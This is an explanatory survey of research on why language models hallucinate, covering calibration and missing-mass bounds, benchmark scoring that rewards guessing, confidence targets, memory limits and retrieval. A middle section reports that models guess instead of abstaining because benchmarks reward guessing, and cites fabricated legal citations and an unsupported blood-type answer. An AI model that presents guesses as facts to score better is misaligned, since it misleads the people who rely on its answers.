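Kalai and Vempala use the missing mass to bound the hallucination rate of a model that generates text without a prompt. They assume an ideal training set of independent documents, each with at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods. They also assume that facts are sparse, meaning that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. Their last assumption, regularity, is that given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future text.

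The bound also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. For a text generator, Kalai and Vempala group all statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals the group's total probability in real text. Its miscalibration is the total variation distance between its distribution and the real distribution after the real probabilities are averaged within each group.

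For example, suppose four true statements have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in real text. A model that gives them 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 is calibrated, because each pair has the right total. Suppose instead that the training data contain only the first two statements, and a cautious model gives each of them 0.5 and everything else zero. The first pair then totals 1 instead of 0.7, so the miscalibration is 0.3, which equals the missing mass.

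The theorem generalises this trade-off. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements, taken together, at least about as much probability as they have in real text. It cannot tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99%, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (truths/falsehoods) − 6.2/√n,

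where n is the number of training documents. Suppose half of the documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, there are 100,000 falsehoods for every truth, and n is a million. The last two terms are then 0.3% and 0.6%, so the model hallucinates at least 49% of the time, minus its miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what, where and when, many of which probably appear only once. The regularity assumption fails if some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns such habits can do better than the bound. The theorem also does not predict that a model will invent article titles, because most titles appear many times online. Court decisions probably do too, yet invented cases are among the best-known hallucinations. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases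 with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity, the subject of the next section, as an explanation for such errors.

### Producing statements and judging them

The original theorem does not include prompts or the option to answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) added both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and derived the bound from a more general result. They show that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and that a model that makes many mistakes in this classification must also generate many errors.

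Half the statements in the classifier's test come from real text, which is assumed to be valid, and half are picked at random from the set of plausible errors. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model would produce it with probability above 1/|E|. A is the set of statements it labels valid.

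1. The classifier is wrong about valid statements outside A and errors inside A. Each half of the test counts for 50%, so twice its error rate equals the real-text probability of falling outside A plus the share of all errors that lie inside A.
2. The model produces each error inside A with probability above 1/|E|. Together, it produces them at least as often as the share of all errors that lie inside A.
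3. Let δ be the difference between the probability of A under the model and in real text. The model produces statements outside A at least as often as real text contains them, minus δ.
4. Valid statements outside A make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because it produces each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of its output outside A is errors.
5. Adding the two kinds of error gives: model's error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

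For example, a question asking for a birthday that is missing from the training data has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model guesses evenly among all 365 dates, no response has a probability above 1/364, so the classifier labels everything invalid. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid responses, which is an error rate of 50%. Since A is empty, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

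The term δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits a base model to a large body of text. Pretraining minimises a loss that is high when the model assigns a low probability to real text. If the model assigned too much or too little total probability to A, rescaling the probabilities in A would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

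As evidence, they reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala, who use the same charts, note that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration of generated text.

### The bound for a singleton rate of 20%

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. Examples that answer "I don't know" do not count as answers. They assume that each question has one correct answer, independent of all the others, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. With probability at least 99%,

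error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and N is 100 million.

1. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%.
2. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46%.
3. The error rate is at least 20% − 0.55% − 1.46% − δ, or about 18% minus miscalibration.

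In their introduction, Kalai and colleagues describe such a case as 20% of birthday facts appearing once, but their formal definition divides by the number of training examples, not the number of facts. In the sample of ten mentions, the rate is 30% under the formal definition and would be 60% if divided by the number of facts.

A matching construction shows that the bound is nearly tight, since an efficient, perfectly calibrated method has an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. With less data, the third term dominates, and at the same singleton rate the bound is vacuous below about 330,000 examples.

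Many hallucinations have nothing to do with missing facts, and a better model can remove some of them. For example, a trigram model chooses each word from the previous two, so it can't use an earlier pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both cases are equally common, the model errs at least half the time, no matter how much text it trains on. Similarly, the language model DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

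### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts repeat in the training data and measured the effect on hallucination. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then generated 10,000 records. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it matched no real one. To control the share of facts seen only once, Miao and Kearns repeated each record a random number of times, drawn from a distribution that makes a few records very common.

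As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to 50%. This supports the direction of the theorem's bound but doesn't test its size. When every fact was seen once, the 50% hallucination rate satisfies the bound only if miscalibration was at least about 50%. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, so they looked only for the qualitative pattern.

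They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating the models. In a training set of 5,000 film records, giving extra weight to 312 of them halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with seven attributes such as birth date, college and employer. For the smallest model, T5-Small, 27.65% of the training examples were facts seen once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, whereas it kept improving slowly in an ordinary run.

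Late repetition, which worked for T5, increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect in any model. Most current chatbots have a decoder-only architecture like GPT-2's, so the 40% reduction is a poor guide to how much repetition would help them.

Miscalibration lowers the theoretical minimum hallucination rate, but it does not by itself lower the actual rate. In the film experiments without extra weighting, miscalibration and hallucination rose together. Miao and Kearns think their intervention works because it shifts probability towards statements the model has learned well. They warn that a model may then mention the repeated facts too often.

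### Innovation instead of calibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, a less calibrated model might avoid it. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows when this works, using the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. This rate is simpler than miscalibration because a developer can estimate it by generating statements and checking what fraction are missing from the training set.

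A model with an innovation rate of zero only repeats statements from its training data. Das and Srivastava assume that those statements are all true, so such a model never hallucinates. For other models, they keep the assumption that facts are sparse and half of the regularity assumption, namely that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

1. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, and let |U| be the number of unseen statements.
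2. At most K unseen statements are true, and each is equally likely to be one of them. The chance that any given one is true is therefore at most K/|U|.
3. On average, then, at least a share 1 − K/|U| of the model's innovation rate goes to falsehoods.

Suppose there are a billion unseen statements and at most a million true ones. An unseen statement is then true with probability at most 0.1%. If a model produces unseen statements 10% of the time, its expected hallucination rate is at least 9.99%. Das and Srivastava also prove a high-probability version of this bound, which gives a hallucination rate of at least 9% with 99% confidence.

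This result does not require the model to be calibrated, but it depends heavily on the assumptions that almost all unseen statements are false and that nothing distinguishes the true ones. Under these assumptions, a model that produces an unseen statement will almost always be wrong. Real models often produce new sentences that are true because they paraphrase a known fact or apply a rule such as addition. Those sentences violate the second assumption, so a high innovation rate does not imply a high hallucination rate for real models.

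Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the missing mass. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions, it does not weaken as the training set grows, but it divides the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the number of true statements. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is below one in five million, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

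One experiment used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews to compare the innovation rate with the share of outputs that judges rejected. The two rates were close for all five judges, one human and four language models. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured the coherence of the outputs, not their truth.

### Abstaining and the incentive to guess

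The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is stronger than their conclusion. They write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because developers can reduce it after pretraining, though this worsens calibration. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

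The birthday bound shows what abstention changes. Suppose every training example gives a date, and a model answers correctly for everyone in the training data and abstains for everyone else. It makes no errors. It also gives "I don't know" more probability than real text does, and the difference δ is exactly the missing mass. With a missing mass of about 20%, δ cancels the singleton rate and the minimum error falls to zero. The model still lacks a fifth of the answers, but it no longer makes them up. (In general, deciding when to abstain can run into limits of computability, which a later section covers.)

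Web search can also reduce these errors, because it supplies facts that the training data lack. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 on the HalluHard benchmark from about 60% to 30%. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. On the research questions, errors about whether a cited source exists fell from 38.6% to 7%, but errors about its content were still at 29.5%, down from 83.9%. In many of these remaining cases the model had found a real source, so missing facts cannot fully explain the errors. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5.

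Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining guessing on the way developers test models. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that may still rate an abstention below a partly false answer.

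Accuracy scores can hide this behaviour. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a comparison on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in which OpenAI's o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but abstained far less and was wrong 75% of the time. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score at most 25 − 75 = −50 points per hundred questions, while a program that always abstained would score zero.

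### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is correct with probability q has an expected score of q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q is greater than t.

At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, at t = 0.75 it is 3 and at t = 0.9 it is 9. The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. With the correct penalty of 3, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 points at 70%.

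Stating the confidence target t lets a single model do well at every value of t, since it can answer more questions when t is low. If the penalty is hidden, the model lacks a number it needs to decide when to answer. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards keep rewarding guessing. They made the case again in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

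The scoring rule only helps if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states this caveat for an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that is sure of its false beliefs will still state them at any target below its confidence.

Other experiments found that models often fail to follow a stated confidence threshold, and that small changes in the instruction's wording can make a large difference. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave models a thousand four-option questions and told them to ask for help if their confidence was below a given percentage. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B asked for help less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, and only 34.4% of the time at higher thresholds.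 When the researchers tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of them led the model to ask for help on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares models' decisions with the confidence they report. Two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, almost always reported confidence above the threshold for answering and almost always answered, which made them seem to follow the threshold well. Another model, SmolLM3, reported a confidence of exactly 75 on 32% to 75% of questions, depending on the test. Such numbers contain little information about which answers are right.

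Training on the rule directly has also been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that put a random target in each training prompt and rewarded the model based on that target. The model struggled to learn a consistent strategy across targets, which the method's developers attributed to noise from sampling the full range of targets.

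These research experiments do not show that the benchmarks on Kalai and colleagues' list have adopted confidence targets. A leaderboard can also discourage guessing by reporting hallucinations separately from accuracy. Voss reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, an unreleased Google model, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2026, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The accuracy threshold matters because a model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero. The figure comes from a news site and does not show whether a change in scoring caused the low rate.

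### Correct output and broad output

A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but it then says less. Another line of theory studies this conflict between validity and breadth without probabilities. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a game called language generation in the limit, in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings.

In the setting Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied, an adversary secretly chooses a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually including every one. After each example, an algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite time, everything it produces belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising,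 because earlier work had shown that identifying the language is impossible for many of the same collections.

The algorithm can succeed by being cautious. Suppose the collection contains the set of all integers and, for each whole number i, the set of integers from −i upwards. Every language in the collection contains the positive integers, so an algorithm that produces only new positive integers never makes a mistake. But if the adversary has chosen all the integers, the algorithm misses every negative one. It could also safely produce any missing number above the lowest example so far, but a number below that example risks an error, because the language may begin there. As lower examples appear, the algorithm can safely go lower too.

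Kalai and colleagues cite further results showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. The severity of this conflict depends on how breadth is defined. One definition is the share of the language that the algorithm eventually produces. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that covers at least half of the language for every countable collection of languages, while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because strings that the adversary reveals first do not count towards the algorithm's share.

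Panigrahi and colleagues then allow the algorithm to make errors forever and limit only their long-run rate. Even a rate of zero allows infinitely many errors. For example, if an algorithm errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the share of steps with errors tends to zero. For some collections, an algorithm can achieve a rate of zero but none can make only finitely many errors. The July 2026 paper also proves a strict hierarchy, in which every rate above zero, up to and including 100%, is the lowest achievable rate for some collection. For one collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

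All of these harder collections are uncountable. There are only countably many computer programs, so the languages that programs can recognise form a countable collection, and the hierarchy does not apply to them. The results also describe what happens eventually, so they give no error rate for a model trained on a fixed amount of text.

Allowing more errors does not always let an algorithm cover more of the language. For any share of the language up to one half and any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which an algorithm can achieve both but cannot improve on either, even by doing worse on the other.

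An error rate per step also doesn't measure how many different falsehoods an algorithm produces. If it repeats one correct string 99 times for every new false one, its error rate is 1%, but nearly all of its distinct strings are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that aren't allowed to repeat a string, and find a strict hierarchy of error rates for these too.

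## Errors forced by limited memory

A model can also make errors about facts in its training data, because it may lack the memory to store them all. Guo and Li (2026) isolate this problem in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume that the model has seen every true statement, so there is no missing mass, and that it may decline to answer. It only has to decide whether a plausible statement belongs to a known set of facts. They prove that a model with limited memory must still make errors. Under a standard training loss, the best use of the memory gives some falsehoods the same confidence as the facts.

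### Bloom filters

Computer scientists studied this task long before language models existed. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, is a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a set, such as a list of malicious web addresses. It starts as a row of zeros. To add an item, the filter computes several pseudo-random positions from it and writes a 1 at each. To check an item, it computes the item's positions and accepts the item if they all contain a 1.

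A stored item always passes the filter, because its bits are never reset to 0. An item outside the set passes only if stored items have set all of its positions to 1. The filter therefore has false positives but no false negatives. With 10 bits of memory and seven positions per stored item, it accepts about 0.8% of items outside the set.

Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that when a set is a tiny part of all possible items, a filter with no false negatives and a false positive rate of ε needs at least log2(1/ε) bits per stored item. With 10 bits per item, the lowest possible rate is therefore 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, about one-eighth of the Bloom filter's rate. Guo and Li describe a filter that matches this bound. It assigns each possible item a random equation in a number system with 1,024 elements, and stores one solution to the equations of all the items in the set. An item outside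 the set satisfies its equation with probability 1/1,024. The solution takes roughly one 10-bit number per stored item. Guo and Li note that this filter is too slow for practical use.

Suppose a language model has 10 bits of memory for each birthday it stores. Every pairing of a possible name with a date is a plausible statement, but very few are true. If the model accepts every stored birthday, it must also accept about 1 in 1,024 falsehoods. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the model accepts an average of 364/1,024 ≈ 0.36 wrong dates per person.

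That average covers all possible names, not only the people in the training data. For a fixed list of people with one birthday each, a model could store each date in log2 365 = 8.5 bits and make no errors about anyone on the list. It could use the remaining 1.5 bits per person to filter out unknown names. About 36% of unknown names would still pass the filter, and the model would give one wrong date for each, so the average would still be 0.36. In this design, all the errors concern people who are not in the training data.

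### The memory needed per fact

Language models can express degrees of confidence, so Guo and Li let the system give each statement a score from 0 to 1. P is the distribution of scores among facts, and Q is the distribution among falsehoods. They prove that the system needs at least as many bits of memory per fact as the KL divergence from P to Q, where memory is the mutual information between the model's parameters and the set of facts. The bound holds in the limit where the number of facts grows while their share of all plausible statements shrinks to zero.

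The proof considers a random set of n facts among u plausible statements, so a share p = n/u of the statements is true.

1. The scores depend on the facts only through the model's memory. By the data-processing inequality, the memory contains at least as much information about the facts as all the scores together reveal.
2. Before anyone sees the scores, the uncertainty about which statements are true is almost u times the entropy of a single true/false label that is "true" with probability p.
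3. After someone sees all the scores, the remaining uncertainty is at most u times the average uncertainty about one label given its own score, because the other scores can only help.
4. Subtracting shows that the scores reveal at least u × I bits, apart from a small correction, where I is the mutual information between one random statement's label and its score. Per fact, this is I/p bits.
5. When facts are rare, nearly all scores belong to falsehoods, so the overall distribution of scores is close to Q. In that case I is approximately p times the KL divergence from P to Q, and dividing by p leaves the KL divergence.

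With 15,145 facts, the correction in step 4 is less than 0.001 bits per fact. For a filter that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of falsehoods, the KL divergence is log2(1/ε), the 1978 result.

The theorem also gives the amount of memory saved by forgetting. A system that may forget 10% of the facts and accept 0.1% of falsehoods needs 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.999) = 8.50 bits per fact, compared with log2(1,000) = 9.97 bits without forgetting. Discarding a random tenth of the facts would reduce the requirement only to 8.97 bits. The best system saves another 0.47 bits because it can choose which facts to forget. In the equation-based filter, this means finding a solution that satisfies any 90% of the equations.

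Forgetting cannot eliminate false positives at a reasonable price. As the false positive rate approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit unless the system rejects everything. (With finitely many plausible statements, the cost cannot exceed that of an exact list of the facts, but that can still be large.)

### Why some falsehoods score as high as facts

Guo and Li prove that a model short of memory wastes memory if it gives doubtful statements middling scores, which a threshold could then reject. This holds even though log-loss, the usual training loss for probabilities, penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones. The loss is −ln(score) for a fact and −ln(1 − score) for a falsehood, so a falsehood with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.5 adds only 0.7.

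The KL divergence from P to Q depends on falsehoods only through how often they receive scores that facts also receive. If a falsehood has a score that no fact has, changing it to 0 reduces the loss and requires no extra memory. In the best system, each falsehood therefore scores either 0 or the same as some fact. A longer optimisation argument shows that all the facts should share a single score x. (This assumes that the permitted losses are too small for a system to meet them by giving every statement the same score.)

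Suppose a system gives every fact the score x. If a share q of falsehoods also receives x, the system needs log2(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, 1 falsehood in 1,024 gets the same score as the facts. If x is 0.9, any threshold below 0.9 accepts these falsehoods along with the facts, and any threshold above 0.9 rejects both.

The theorem does not require x to be high, because the best value depends on how training weights the two kinds of error. If the average loss on facts counts as much as the average loss on falsehoods, the best shared score is 1/(1 + q), or 99.9% when q is 1/1,024. If there were a million falsehoods for every fact and training weighted every statement equally, the best shared score would be about 0.1%. The model would then give these falsehoods and the facts the same low score, and a confidence target would make it abstain on both.

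For yes/no decisions, Guo and Li's result also covers models that fall short of this optimum, because it applies to any rule that accepts or rejects statements using the same memory, including a chain of checks that ends in one score. A stricter threshold reduces false positives only by rejecting more facts, and no threshold can beat the theorem's limit for the available memory.

### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

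To test the predicted pattern, Guo and Li trained small transformers with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters from scratch to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings (the "facts") from all other 15-letter strings (the "falsehoods"). Each training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of new random falsehoods. Whenever the facts' scores were concentrated, a visible share of falsehoods received the same high scores. The KL divergence between the score distributions for facts and falsehoods was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the networks reached.

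The 12% figure shows that the errors had roughly the predicted shape, but not how much memory the networks used, because the KL divergence is only a lower bound on that memory. The memory per fact was also very small. In one setting, the minimum was 1.61 bits per fact. With that much memory, a theoretically optimal system gives about a third of all falsehoods the same score as the facts.

In a robustness test, Guo and Li made facts a larger share of the plausible strings. The KL divergence was 12% to 17% above the minimum when facts made up 3% of the strings, and 40% to 45% above it when they made up 30%. They give the share in their main experiment as about 0.3%, which does not match their description of 15,145 facts out of 26^15 strings, or about one in 10^17.

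They also used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, to recognise 10,000 identifiers, which were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. Across twelve runs, the KL divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster, but the runs with real ISBNs were no closer to the minimum than those with random numbers. Some of the false ISBNs may belong to real books outside the 10,000, but the experiment counts them as false because the model was not trained on them.

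### How many bits a parameter stores

Applying the theorem to a real model requires knowing how much the model can store. Researchers estimate this by training models on random data, which leave little to learn except the data themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits a model needs to recall them as accurately as it does. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text a model processes. They measured how much the trained model helps compress the sequences, and enlarged the dataset until the total saving stopped growing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels.

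| Measurement | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit parameters | Random sequences | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit parameters | Random sequences | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | Biographies | 2 |
| Guo and Li, trained from scratch | Random strings | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | Biographies | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78–0.83 |
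| Allen-Zhu and Li, parameters compressed to 4 bits | Biographies | 0.7 |
| Guo and Li, LoRA parameters only | Identifiers | 0.17–0.27 |

None of these values is a proven upper limit on capacity. Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best parameters, so their method gives a lower bound. The only certain upper limit is the number of bits in the parameters.

Capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size, and a simple model suggests why. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a square table of d² parameters that links p inputs to outputs, and finds that accuracy depends on p log p/d². With about p possible outputs, each link contains log2 p bits, so this ratio is essentially the number of bits per parameter.

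The training data also affect how much of its capacity a model uses. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though the model saw each one 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Larger models may need fewer repetitions. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can memorise a random binary sequence after seeing it once.

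At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters stores 14 billion bits. If it used all of them to store 1.4 billion arbitrary facts, it would have 10 bits per fact. If none of the facts were lost, it would accept at least 1 in 1,024 falsehoods as true. With twice as many facts, it would have 5 bits per fact and accept at least 1 in 32.

The amount of real-world knowledge that fits into a model is harder to estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

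### Applying the bound to a chatbot

A chatbot also needs memory for grammar, reasoning and everything else it has learned. Guo and Li show that when total memory is fixed, information about these general patterns leaves less room for random facts. They argue that training favours the patterns because learning them reduces the loss more. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times. At 2 bits per parameter, however, that model had room for more than 1,000 bits per profile. Its errors therefore probably come more from the small number of repetitions than from a lack of space.

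The theorem assumes that the facts are random. If they follow a pattern, a model can store the pattern and needs fewer bits. The theorem also assumes that true statements are a tiny share of the plausible ones, so the sparse-limit formula is a poor guide to a multiple-choice test with four options. It applies to how a model judges statements rather than to what it generates. A model that would accept a false birthday when asked about it may never produce that date itself.

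### Adding memory through retrieval

Developers can enlarge the memory budget without changing the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches an external store and gives the results to the model along with the question. Guo and Li's theorem still applies to the combined system, but the store now counts as memory. An exact list of the 15,145 strings in their first experiment takes about 58 bits per string, or 110 kilobytes. This is around 30 times the amount of information stored by the network with one parameter per string, but a negligible amount of disk space.

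Developers can also add memory inside the model. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a method that writes facts about a user into rows of a memory table. Recall was at least 98% for up to 1,000 facts when each fact had its own rows. In a smaller model where the facts shared a table, recall fell from 68% with 100 facts to 35% with 1,000.

External storage helps only if the system finds the right entry. Many search systems represent each question and document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings best match the question's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of this list limits which combinations of documents any question can retrieve. They used this result to build a test called LIMIT, which the best embedding models of the time failed even though its questions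 were simple.

The model may also misuse what the search returns. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about a user's blood type. The search finds only that the user exercises and had a health check last year, and the model answers "O+". The survey *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in up to 33% of cases. It adds that when an AI agent searches repeatedly, a false claim from one step can influence the next search and so reinforce itself.

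Supplying more text can make a model more likely to make up answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models on questions about people and things that did not exist in the supplied documents. As the text grew longer, the rate at which the open model GLM-4.6 made up answers rose from 10.2% to 78.6%. Most models made up answers more often with longer inputs, but Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000.

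When the store lacks an answer, a model may answer from its own parameters, where the original memory limit still applies. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls this parametric leakage. Such answers are often correct for well-known facts, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. To detect it, the paper proposes asking questions whose answers are known to be missing from the store. A system that answers one of these questions, even correctly, is not relying on the store.

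## Why accurate models retain their training data

A model with too little memory loses some of the facts in its training data. But an accurate model may also have to keep details that are useless for its task, and these can include private information such as phone numbers. Researchers have proved lower bounds on how much it must keep. They began by asking what a learner loses by ignoring examples that appear only once.

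### Rare examples and the long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of subgroups. Photos of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subgroups are common, but there is a long tail of rare ones, many of which contribute a single example. Feldman assumes that the learner is not given the subgroups' frequencies in advance and often cannot predict a subgroup's label without an example from it.

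Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photos drawn from a larger population. Four common subgroups make up 40% of that population. Another 50% comes from 500 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The last 10% comes from 10,000 outlier subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000.

1. Each uncommon subgroup has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so about 184 of them do.
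2. Each outlier subgroup has a 1% chance of appearing exactly once, so about 99 of them do.
3. Knowing the label of an uncommon subgroup helps with 0.1% of future photos. The 184 single examples are therefore worth 18.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the 99 outliers only 0.1 points.
4. The learner sees 283 single examples and cannot tell the two kinds apart. On average, each is worth 18.5/283 = 0.065 points.

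A learner that could discard only the 99 outliers would lose almost no accuracy. If it discards 99 single examples at random, it loses about 6.5 percentage points. If it always mislabels photos from subgroups it has not learned, its error rate starts at 28%, the share of photos from subgroups missing from the training data. Discarding all 283 single examples then raises the error rate to 47%.

Feldman's theorem generalises step 4. Call a training example a singleton if it is the only one from its subgroup. A learner's error exceeds the best possible error by at least τ₁ times the number of singletons it mislabels, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and mislabelling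 one adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the error. With ten equally common labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so a learner that ignores singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. If no subgroup has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, the loss is negligible.

Feldman calls a label memorized if the model usually predicts it after training on the example, but rarely does so after training on the rest of the data. In a long-tailed dataset, an accurate learner may even have to memorize wrong labels. If a rare example has a wrong label, the learner has no similar examples to correct it with, and predicting the given label is still the most accurate strategy as long as most labels are right.

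Training with differential privacy prevents this kind of memorization. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues in which it reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from 92.8% to 82.7% on a dataset of house numbers. This drop fits the theory but is only indirect evidence for it, because private training also adds noise that can reduce accuracy in other ways.

### Storing details that do not matter

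A label is only a small part of an example. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked how much of the whole example a model has to store. They measure retention as the number of bits that an observer could learn about the dataset from the model, if the observer already knew the exact distribution of the data but not which examples the learner received. Formally, this is the mutual information between model and dataset, given the distribution. General knowledge about the task does not count, because the observer already has it.

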